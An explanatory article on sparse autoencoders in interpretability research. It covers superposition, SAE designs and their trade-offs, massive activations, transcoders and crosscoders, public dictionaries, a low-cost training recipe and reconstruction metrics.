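# Finding sparse features in language models and testing them by reconstruction

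## What features are, and the two meanings of rebuilding an input

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers write the training procedure but not the rules the trained network follows, and the numbers it computes to make a prediction are unlabelled. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent and how the network uses them. One of its main tools since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that describes one of the model's internal vectors as a few active entries from a large learned catalogue, then rebuilds the vector from those entries. Researchers call the catalogue a dictionary and each entry a latent. They hope that latents match features, which are properties of the text or of the computation that the model represents, such as a passage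 being in French or the subject of a sentence being singular.

An SAE can rebuild a vector well without finding the model's features. Much of the dispute over SAEs is about how strongly good reconstruction suggests that the SAE has found them.

### One sentence through a model

A competent model should continue the words "The athlete that the managers like" with "does", not "do". This example comes from a grammar benchmark that Arora, Wu and colleagues ran on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

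The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Assume one token per word here, so six. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length; in Pythia-410M, a small open model popular in this research, the list has 1,024 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. An attention block moves information between positions, so that something about "athlete" can reach the position of "like". An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so that after layer *i*

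residual stream(*i*) = residual stream(*i* − 1) + attention output(*i*) + MLP output(*i*).

After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token, "like", into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. If the model gets the verb right, the activation for "like" must at some layer reflect that the subject is singular, even though the nearest noun is plural. An interpretability researcher would like to read that information from the activation, but sees only a thousand or more unlabelled decimals.

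### Why single neurons disappoint

Neurons are the obvious place to start looking for features. An MLP block expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each one separately. The standard example is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, the axes of this space are special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate all its coordinates and undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights without changing what the model computes, so there is no particular reason for any single entry to mean anything.

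Some neurons are easy to interpret, but many are not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they learn little from seeing that it is active.

A second failure, which is easier to miss, is that a property can have no neuron of its own. The same team looked for a neuron that tracks Arabic script and found only one with any Arabic among its twenty strongest examples. One of those examples was Arabic, eighteen were English and one was Cyrillic. Yet the team showed by other means that the network does distinguish Arabic script.

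The case against neurons is sometimes overstated. Some neurons that appear to mix unrelated concepts are responding to an ambiguous word. In a test with words that have several senses, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that about 57% of the input pairs activating the flagged neurons shared a word form and did not involve a genuinely different concept. Neurons can also work well for locating a computation, as opposed to naming its parts. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons almost fully account for Llama's choice of verb on the agreement benchmark, which is roughly the number of SAE latents needed. Earlier comparisons used the output of the MLP block instead of the neurons inside it, which made the neuron-based account about a hundred times larger.

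### Superposition

The leading explanation for why a network would mix Korean with HTTP requests is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. A readout along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference is small if most features are absent most of the time.

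Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand, in which two features share a single number *h*. The first feature, when present, adds 1 to *h*, and the second subtracts 1. Each is present independently with probability *p*. A decoder treats a positive *h* as the first feature and a negative *h* as the second. It is wrong only when both are present, which has probability *p*², because they cancel to zero, the same value as when neither is present. The explained variance for each feature (the share of its variation that the decoder captures) is 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), or about 0.99 at *p* = 1%. A purely linear decoder, with no cut-off at zero, never exceeds 0.5 however rare the features are. Recovering both features accurately from one number therefore requires both sparse features and a nonlinear decoder.

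Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers said they did not know how much of this would carry over to real networks.

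If a model has more features than dimensions, they cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If two perpendicular features are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues add a case in which training itself favours a polysemantic neuron. They consider one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own correct next token. Reserving the neuron for one context gives an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82, while sharing it between two contexts lowers the loss to ln 2, about 0.69. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accordingly still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. That seems right, and it matters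 here because the usual argument for SAEs starts from superposition.

### What would have to be true for a dictionary to undo it

Suppose the hypothesis holds. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

*h* ≈ *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*w*ₙ,

with far more terms than *h* has entries and almost all the weights *f* at zero. Undoing superposition means finding the directions *w* and, for each activation, the few weights that are not zero. In general a problem with more unknowns than equations has no unique solution. Sparsity can rescue it. In compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies this situation, suitable directions allow exact recovery from a vector whose length grows in proportion to the number of features active at once, and only logarithmically with the total number of features.

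That result depends on three conditions, and a language model may violate any of them. First, each feature must be a single direction. Shi and colleagues discuss evidence that some models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions, though whether the circle is one feature or several correlated ones is disputed. Second, only a few features can be active at once. Third, the directions of the active features must not cancel. For example, if three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, a ReLU decoder can perfectly recover any one that is active alone. But when all three are equally active, they sum to zero, the same as when none is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

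Compressed sensing also assumes that the directions are already known. An SAE has to learn them, which requires data in which every feature appears often enough and a training procedure that favors the true directions over other dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well. Some theorems guarantee that the true directions will be learned, but only under assumptions about how the activations arose, and a theorem can't show that a language model's activations meet those assumptions. An SAE returns a reconstruction whether or not the assumptions hold, with no indication of when they fail.

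### From visual cortex to language models

The idea came from neuroscience. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that brains encode the world with few cells active at a time. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field broke natural photographs into sparse components. Barez and colleagues recount that these components looked surprisingly like the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied the same kind of decomposition to a language model's residual stream.

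In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at the AI safety company Conjecture ran a trial on artificial activations. They built these from directions they chose, twice as many as there were dimensions, and made some features more common than others and some likely to occur together. They then trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the activations, penalising it for using many latents at once. They were mildly surprised that the learned dictionary matched the original directions. The match held across a nearly tenfold range of penalty strengths, and dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary still recovered almost all the directions.

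When the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder rebuilt its inputs well but missed the true directions. The researchers could see this only because they already knew the true directions, which nobody knows for a real model. When they tried a small six-layer transformer, the results looked different enough from those on the toy data that they drew no firm conclusion.

Two papers applied the method to language models in 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of two Pythia models. One of their latents is active almost exclusively on apostrophes, and subtracting it from the stream mostly lowers the model's score for a following "s". Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations from the neuron layer of their one-layer transformer and trained dictionaries of between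 512 and 131,072 latents on them. One of these latents tracks the missing Arabic script. Its direction draws on many neurons, 27 of which contribute with a weight of at least 0.1.

### Two inputs, two kinds of rebuilding

The phrase "reconstructs the input" is ambiguous because the language model takes text as input, while the autoencoder takes an activation. For the word "like" in the example sentence, an SAE for Pythia-410M receives an activation of 1,024 numbers and has to return something close to it. The SAE does not receive the six words and is not trained to produce them.

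The common SAE scores all evaluate the rebuilt activation. Reconstruction error and explained variance compare the rebuilt vector with the original directly. A further test puts the rebuilt vector back into the running model and measures how much the model's predictions suffer, but it doesn't measure whether anyone could recover the prompt. Text inversion does try to recover the prompt, and its scores count words or tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) makes the underlying claim in its title, where "injective" means that two different inputs never produce the same result. But *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that a transformer's individual operations are not one-to-one on arbitrary vectors, and calls models invertible only in a sense that restricts the inputs.

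Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. Two prompts that differ in one word may give only slightly different activations, and an SAE that captures 90% of the variance can lose that difference. Conversely, a program might recover every word of a prompt from an activation without its users learning what each part of the vector represents.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method in which one language model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the score measures how similar the rebuilt activation is to the original, so the method belongs with SAEs. It resembles text inversion because it turns an activation into words, but the words are only an intermediate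 step.

### Four claims about a latent

When an SAE rebuilds activations well and one of its latents looks meaningful, people tend to say that the researchers "found a feature". That phrase can cover at least four claims. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes recoverability (the dictionary recovered the true underlying features), semantic interpretability (the latent has a meaning one can describe and test), mechanistic faithfulness (the model uses the latent in its own computation) and behavioural utility (the latent helps with some task). For the Arabic latent from 2023, the evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

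There is good evidence that this latent responds to Arabic script. The script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The share drops to 25% at the latent's weakest activations, so the description fits strong activations much better than weak ones.

Showing that the model uses a feature requires a separate test. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that an autoencoder trained on activations could pick up patterns in the data that don't affect what the model writes. They therefore subtracted the latent while the model ran, and the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters.

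The claim to have recovered a true feature is less well supported. The team trained a second transformer from a different random start and found a latent in it whose activity correlates with that of the original Arabic latent at 0.91. This is encouraging, but two runs of one method on the same data could produce the same error. The original latent is also often inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic latent is active in exactly those places. The dictionary cannot settle whether the model has one Arabic feature or several. The team stayed agnostic about whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

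Nobody needs an SAE to detect Arabic script, because the characters occupy known ranges of the Unicode standard, which the team itself used to evaluate the latent. A feature's usefulness also depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to systems that remove information about a text's language because it interferes with multilingual search, and to others that amplify it to control which language a model answers in.

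Low reconstruction error, which is not one of the four, means that the chosen latents reproduce the activations closely by some measure. Quite different dictionaries can achieve this. Shi and colleagues grade claims on six levels, one of which is for reconstructions that preserve the model's behaviour when they replace the original activations. They place this level below causal use and below a faithful account of the mechanism, because a substitute can preserve behaviour without reproducing the original computation.

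## Recording activations and training the dictionary

Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, so the latents a researcher studies depend on how they recorded the activations and on the training objective. The researcher chooses a model, a location inside it and a body of text, then runs the text through the model and saves the activations at that location. The autoencoder is trained on these saved activations.

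### Choosing what to record

Researchers choose a layer and a site to record from. The site can be the residual stream, or the output that an attention or MLP block adds to the stream. A residual-stream activation combines everything the earlier layers have written, while a block's output isolates one contribution. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recorded the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The residual stream has fewer entries than an MLP block has neurons (128 against 512 in the one-layer transformer from 2023), so training the dictionary takes less compute. Recording the stream also helps if several layers build one feature jointly. The team picked the middle layer because they expected abstract features there.

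At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, recorded GPT-4's activations at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised in predicting the next token. Such choices are educated guesses. A team with enough computing power can instead train dictionaries for every layer, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did for Google's Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*, at the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output.

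The text matters because an SAE can't learn a direction for something that hardly ever occurs in its training data. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an SAE design may appear better only because its training text had better coverage. Most teams use text similar to the model's own training data. This is harder for chat models, because their developers train them further on conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) trained the SAE on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it to conversations with the later versions. McDougall and colleagues at Google started from the base model's SAE and trained it further on the chat model's replies to real users' prompts. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded activations from chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on educational web pages. Anyone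 can obtain those pages, so others can repeat the work, but they contain little of the back-and-forth in which a chat model's distinctive behaviour appears. Of the three approaches, McDougall and colleagues' comes closest to how people use a chat model.

### Storing and scaling the activations

Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million passages through their one-layer model and kept the activations for 250 tokens from each, 10 billion vectors in all. They shuffled the vectors so that each training batch of 8,192 came from many different passages, and they used no vector twice. The model has 512 neurons, so at two bytes per number the vectors take up about 10 terabytes. For the first Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, some two thousand times as much. The project used about 15% as much computation as training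 the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

The next step is to scale the activations, because their typical length can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. If every activation doubles in length, the squared reconstruction error quadruples but a penalty on the sizes of the latents only doubles, so settings that work at one layer fail at another. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all activations by one constant, chosen so that their average squared length equalled the number of entries in each activation vector. McDougall and colleagues did the same with a target of 1, then absorbed the constant into the SAE's weights after training so the SAE could take raw activations.

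Gao and colleagues subtracted from each vector the mean of its own entries and then rescaled it to length 1. This discards the differences in length between tokens' activation vectors. Scaling every vector by a single constant preserves those differences, which becomes a problem when a few tokens have enormous activations.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write *x* for an activation and *f* for the list of latents, which is usually much longer than *x*. The standard SAE of 2023 is

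encoder: *f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *a*)

decoder: *x̂* = *Df* + *b*

loss: ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ), averaged over the training activations.

The matrix *E* has one row for each latent. Multiplying a row by the activation gives that latent a score. The bias *a* shifts the score, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero, which gives the latent's size. Each column of *D* is one latent's direction, and these columns are the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's size, adds up the results, and then adds the bias *b*, which stands for a typical activation. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latents' sizes. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *a* and *b* in small steps to lower the loss.

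The loss as written can be lowered without making the latents any sparser, because halving every latent and doubling every direction halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every direction at length 1. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary but multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its direction.

The encoder is deliberately weak. Slower methods run a new search for the best combination of directions for each activation. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic ones and set them aside, partly because an SAE handles very large datasets better. They also worried that a strong search might recover features that the language model can't extract from its own activations. An encoder that resembles one of the model's MLP layers should have about the same power as the model. However, it has to use one fixed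 set of weights for every activation, and Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer work that tries to close the resulting gap.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The biases are zero and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). Two simple ways to rebuild it exactly are to use the first two latents, at sizes 1.2 and 1.6, or the third alone at size 2, because 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The squared error is zero either way, but the L1 penalty favors the second because its sizes add up to 2 instead of 2.8.

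Unfortunately the penalty also shrinks the latent it favours. Let the third latent have size *s* and let λ be 0.4. The loss is then

(2 − *s*)² + 0.4*s*.

At *s* = 2 this comes to 0.8. The minimum is 0.76, at *s* = 1.8, where the error contributes 0.04 and the penalty 0.72. The reconstruction becomes (1.08, 1.44), which has the right direction but is 10% too short. Researchers call this shrinkage. For one latent acting alone, the penalty subtracts λ/2, here 0.2, whatever the latent's size. A latent that should be 0.5 therefore loses 40%, and one that should be below 0.2 becomes zero.

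The encoder still has to produce the answer that the loss rewards. If each row of *E* copies the matching direction, the three scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. All are positive, so the ReLU passes them and the decoder returns (2.4, 3.2), twice the activation. Training has to tilt the rows away from the directions, or make the biases negative, to suppress latents that merely overlap with the right one. Bricken and colleagues saw this tilt in three latents for different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data in letters and digits. The encoder rows pointed further apart than the three directions, which were similar.

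### What the other designs fix, and what they cost

Most later designs try to keep few latents active without shrinking their activations. Google DeepMind describes the underlying difficulty as a conflict between detecting which features are present and estimating how strong they are. The L1 penalty tries to limit how many latents are active by penalizing how strongly they activate.

In a Gated SAE, one part of the encoder selects which latents are on and another sets their sizes, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the first. In the worked example, the gate would select the third latent and the other part could output its full size of 2. Gated SAEs can be hard to train reliably. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compared five designs on eight models. One of its Gated runs on Qwen-2.5-7B diverged, and the Gated results on another model were sensitive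 to how sparsity was calibrated.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a lower one becomes zero. With scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 2 and a threshold of 1.8 for each, only the third latent stays active, with a value of 2. The number of active latents can vary from token to token. The penalty now counts active latents directly, so it doesn't shrink them. But the count doesn't change when a threshold moves slightly, so ordinary training has no slope to follow. Designers therefore use an approximate slope near the threshold, which adds a setting that affects how well the thresholds train.

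TopK is simpler. It keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so with *k* = 1 the worked example comes out exactly right. The loss is just the squared error, with no penalty and so no λ to tune. Gao and colleagues found that TopK rebuilt activations better than the L1 design at the same sparsity, and that the gap widened with scale. Its weakness is that *k* is the same for every token. A comma gets as many latents as a dense technical term, so *k* may be too large for the comma and too small for the term.

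BatchTopK applies the budget of active latents to a whole batch. For 4,096 tokens and *k* = 64, it keeps the 262,144 highest scores across the batch, so some tokens use more latents than others. During training, whether a latent is active on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. After training, BatchTopK uses an estimated fixed threshold instead, so each token can be processed independently. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK, but comparisons with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B gave mixed results for the model's predictions.

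Matryoshka SAEs address a different fault, absorption. Suppose one latent responds to prepositions and another to the word "of". Activating both on "of" is less sparse than activating one, so training can build the preposition information into the direction for "of". The preposition latent then doesn't activate on "of", one of the most common prepositions, and someone reading the latents would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat "of" as a preposition.

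The Matryoshka design adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, for example the first 128 latents, the first 512, and so on up to the full set. The first 128 have to reconstruct the activations without the more specialised latents that come later, so a general latent among them can't rely on a later one to handle "of". In *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a release of such dictionaries, one frequently active latent for Gemma 2 2B does roughly track prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, though very noisily. The release also warns of feature hedging, in which a small dictionary merges features that often occur together because it has too few latents to separate them. The nested loss can be combined with any of the other designs, as Gemma Scope 2 does with JumpReLU.

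It is hard to say which of these designs is best, because a design can improve reconstruction without making its latents any easier to interpret. McDougall and colleagues write that they are now more excited about using SAEs on real problems than about researching new SAE architectures.

### A few very large activations

A language model's activations often include a few huge outliers, called massive activations. They occur in a few entries at a few tokens, often the first token of the text. Models appear to use them to create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of their content. Delisle and Tan found that, in the middle layers of ten models, these outliers cause 70% to 99.9% of all variation to lie along one direction, the first principal component. An SAE trained on squared error therefore reduces its loss most by reconstructing that direction accurately.

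TopK has no good way to choose between solutions that reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and a token has the activation (10, 0). One latent with the direction (1, 0) can reconstruct it at size 10. Two latents with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at size 6.25, can also reconstruct it, because their second entries cancel. If the budget allows two latents, both solutions have zero error under TopK. An L1 penalty would favor the first, since 10 is less than 12.5. With a budget of 64 latents in thousands of dimensions, there are unlimited equally good solutions, and each training run reaches a different one.

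This wastes capacity. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents went towards rebuilding this one direction. Only 38 to 106 latents in each dictionary are involved, about 1% of those in use, but they matter more than their number suggests. Removing one upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the removed latent looks important.

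Delisle and Tan's remedy, the bypass, handles the dominant direction separately so that the SAE doesn't have to reconstruct it. They find the direction *v* from a sample of activations, subtract the average activation from *x*, and remove the part of the remainder that lies along *v*. They train the SAE on what is left, then add the removed part and the average back to its reconstruction before returning it to the language model. The bypass requires one extra number per token. It cut the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. The stronger argument for the bypass is that in every affected model, the most important latents became much more likely to reappear in another run.

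Simpler methods may be enough, depending on the model. Leaving out the first token of each text lowers the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. Alibaba's Qwen-Scope team dropped activations of extreme length. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs at 5, 10 and 20 times the median length, and each removed about 0.8% of the activations at the layers they tested, so the exact cutoff hardly matters. However, an SAE trained this way is never trained on the excluded tokens. Rescaling every vector to the same length, as Gao and colleagues did, also removes most of the imbalance. Researchers can also add a small L1 penalty to TopK. On GPT-2 this made the top latents consistent between runs and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%. A researcher can check whether any of this is necessary by first measuring the dominant direction's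 share. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B it was only 11%, and the bypass did not improve consistency.

### Width, sparsity and dead latents

A wider dictionary can hold rarer features. Bricken and colleagues kept finding more of them as they increased the width, and saw no sign that they had found all the features in their tiny model. But width can also improve reconstruction without revealing any structure. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single latent, because it would have one to match every direction and size. Better reconstruction from a wider SAE is therefore weak evidence that the extra latents are worth having.

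Training a large SAE also takes a lot of computation. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to level off grew roughly as the 0.65th power of the number of latents, so ten times as many latents need about 4.5 times as many tokens. Computation grows with the number of latents times the number of tokens, so it rises about 45-fold. Larger language models also needed wider SAEs to reach the same error.

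Researchers control L0, the average number of active latents, differently depending on the design. With an L1 penalty, they try several values of λ and measure the resulting L0. TopK sets L0 directly. For JumpReLU, McDougall and colleagues penalised the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target. They also penalised latents that were active too often, and a strong version of this penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

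Nobody knows the right L0 for a real model, and a wrong value can greatly reduce how many features the dictionary recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them at *k* = 20 and only 23.4% at *k* = 50. Published dictionaries for language models use between 10 and nearly 300 active latents per token.

Many latents in a large dictionary end up unused. If a latent's score never rises above zero, it contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training doesn't change it and it stays at zero. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it has been inactive for 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when training included no countermeasures.

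Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling them. At four points in training, they found latents that had not activated for 12,500 steps. They gave each one a new direction, copied from an activation that the SAE reconstructed poorly, and a weak encoder row so that it would at first activate only on similar inputs. This worked better than reinitializing the latents randomly but caused sudden jumps in the loss. Gao and colleagues used two gentler measures. They initialized the encoder rows as copies of the decoder directions, and they added a small loss term that trains the most promising dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

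Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, of which about 2%, 35% and 65% were dead. That left roughly 12 million live latents in the largest. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 had only 16 million latents, but 7% were dead, which left about 15 million. Live latents can still be useless. Bricken and colleagues found a group of latents that were each active about once in ten million tokens, and almost none of them had a discernible meaning.

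### Transcoders and crosscoders

A transcoder describes what an MLP block does, whereas an SAE describes the model's state at one point. The transcoder encodes the block's input into a few latents and predicts the block's output from them, so its loss compares the prediction with the true output instead of the input. When the attention patterns are held fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on a later one is linear, which makes such effects much easier to trace.

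Part of an MLP block's computation is close to linear, and using latents for that part is wasteful. A skip transcoder therefore adds a direct linear path from input to output and uses latents only for the rest. Nora Belrose proposed this design in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025). McDougall and colleagues found that the extra path improved reconstruction at the same L0.

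Some results for transcoders have been unfavourable. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), replacing an MLP block's output with a plain transcoder's prediction hurt Gemma 2 2B more than replacing it with an SAE's reconstruction. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, which is given the output it has to rebuild, while a transcoder must compute that output from the block's input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also suggests in its subtitle that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

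Crosscoders extend the SAE by joining the activations from several layers, or from two different models, and reconstructing them all with one set of latents. Each latent has a separate direction for every layer or model, so a feature that persists through four layers can be a single latent instead of four similar ones in four dictionaries. In some versions, each latent reads from only one layer and writes to that layer and later ones, so activations from later layers aren't used to reconstruct earlier ones.

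A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to several MLP blocks, predicting their outputs from their inputs. The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, because each latent has a direction for every later layer. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They saved time by starting from dictionaries they had already trained on single layers.

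### From one layer to production models

Anthropic trained its 2023 dictionaries, the widest of which had 256 latents per neuron, on activations from a model too small for practical use. Bricken and colleagues reported that more data made the latents subjectively "sharper", but they had no measurement that could confirm this. Critics could also reasonably doubt that the method would work on a model large enough to be useful.

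In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, using the L1 design with λ = 5. They chose the length of the largest run by measuring how the loss fell with computation in smaller runs. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The team chose their settings using the training loss because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that it was the best guide.

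A month later Gao and colleagues published their run on GPT-4, which used TopK to train 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,500 tokens per latent. The 2025 dictionary for GPT-4o used in *Persona Features* was also trained with TopK (*k* = 64), but it had only 2.1 million latents and used 136 billion tokens, or about 65,000 per latent.

Few researchers outside the companies that build frontier models can record those models' activations, so most work relies on open models and the dictionaries that others have trained for them. The table draws on He and colleagues' comparison and on McDougall and colleagues' own account of Gemma Scope 2. All four sets of dictionaries cover the residual stream.

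| Dictionaries | Models | Other sites | Latents | Design | Training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | attention, MLP, transcoders | 32,000 and 128,000 | TopK | public |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | attention, MLP, transcoders, crosscoders | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU | proprietary |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | none | 32,000 to 80,000 | TopK | proprietary |
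| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3 chat models, 1.7B to 8B | attention, MLP (not for 8B) | 16,000 and 65,000 | JumpReLU | public |

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, is the broadest of these. Every dictionary has a second version for the chat model, and some come in several copies trained from different random starts, so that users can test whether a latent recurs. McDougall and colleagues gave a few dictionaries a short final round of training in which the loss also included the change in the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. The usual squared error treats all parts of an activation alike, whether or not the model uses them, while the added term favours latents that matter to the output.

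Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson changed the SAE's input instead of its loss (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2026). They averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. An SAE normally produces a separate list of active latents for every token, and many of these latents concern syntax or particular words. With 64 active latents per token, the lists for a 500-token reply contain 32,000 entries. Averaging over the turn reduces this to 64.

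They tested this on the middle layer of a Qwen-2.5-7B chat model. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the model wrongly answered 95. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A Claude judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a full description of a turn in 77% of comparisons. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten from the latents alone, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged latents and 95% with the ordinary ones. Averaging is therefore useful for searching long transcripts for a general kind of behaviour, but poor for finding the exact word at which something happened.

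### A run that one person can afford

A student with one rented graphics processor (GPU) can run the standard set-up of Delisle and Tan. For Pythia-1.4B, whose activations have 2,048 entries, the steps are as follows.

1. Run 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text through the model, in passages of at most 128 tokens, and save the residual stream after the middle block. At two bytes per number this takes about 20 gigabytes.
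2. Subtract the average activation, find the dominant direction from the first 50,000 vectors and remove it. It accounts for 96% of the variance in this model, so the step is worth the trouble.
3. Train a TopK SAE with 8,192 latents, four for each entry of the activation, and *k* = 64. Start the encoder as a copy of the decoder and keep the directions at length 1.
4. Take 20,000 steps with 4,096 activations each, using the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0003.

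The SAE has about 34 million weights, and training requires roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each of 82 million examples, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ in total. At an effective 10 trillion operations a second, a modest rate for a data-centre GPU, training takes just under half an hour. Recording the activations adds perhaps a quarter of an hour. One to two GPU-hours is a sensible allowance once loading and evaluation are included.

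This small run passes over the same 5 million activations about sixteen times, whereas Bricken et al. found it important not to repeat data. A property that appears once in a million tokens occurs about five times in the collection, so the dictionary will probably have no latent for it. For comparison, the Matryoshka release for Gemma 2 2B used 750 million tokens, and He et al. used between 5 and 9 billion, on fourteen GPUs.

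## Measuring how well the activation is rebuilt

The training run on Pythia-1.4B gives the student a dictionary and a squared error. The error is hard to judge on its own because it depends on how large the activations are and how many latents the dictionary used.

### Explained variance and L0

The squared error for one activation is ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², the difference between each entry and its rebuilt value, squared and added up. To remove the effect of scale, researchers divide its average by the error they would get from guessing the mean activation μ every time:

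explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*x* − μ‖²).

The fraction of variance explained is 1 if the dictionary rebuilds every activation exactly and 0 if it always returns the mean activation, which it can do with its bias alone. Some papers instead report one minus this value, as the fraction of variance unexplained or the normalised squared error.

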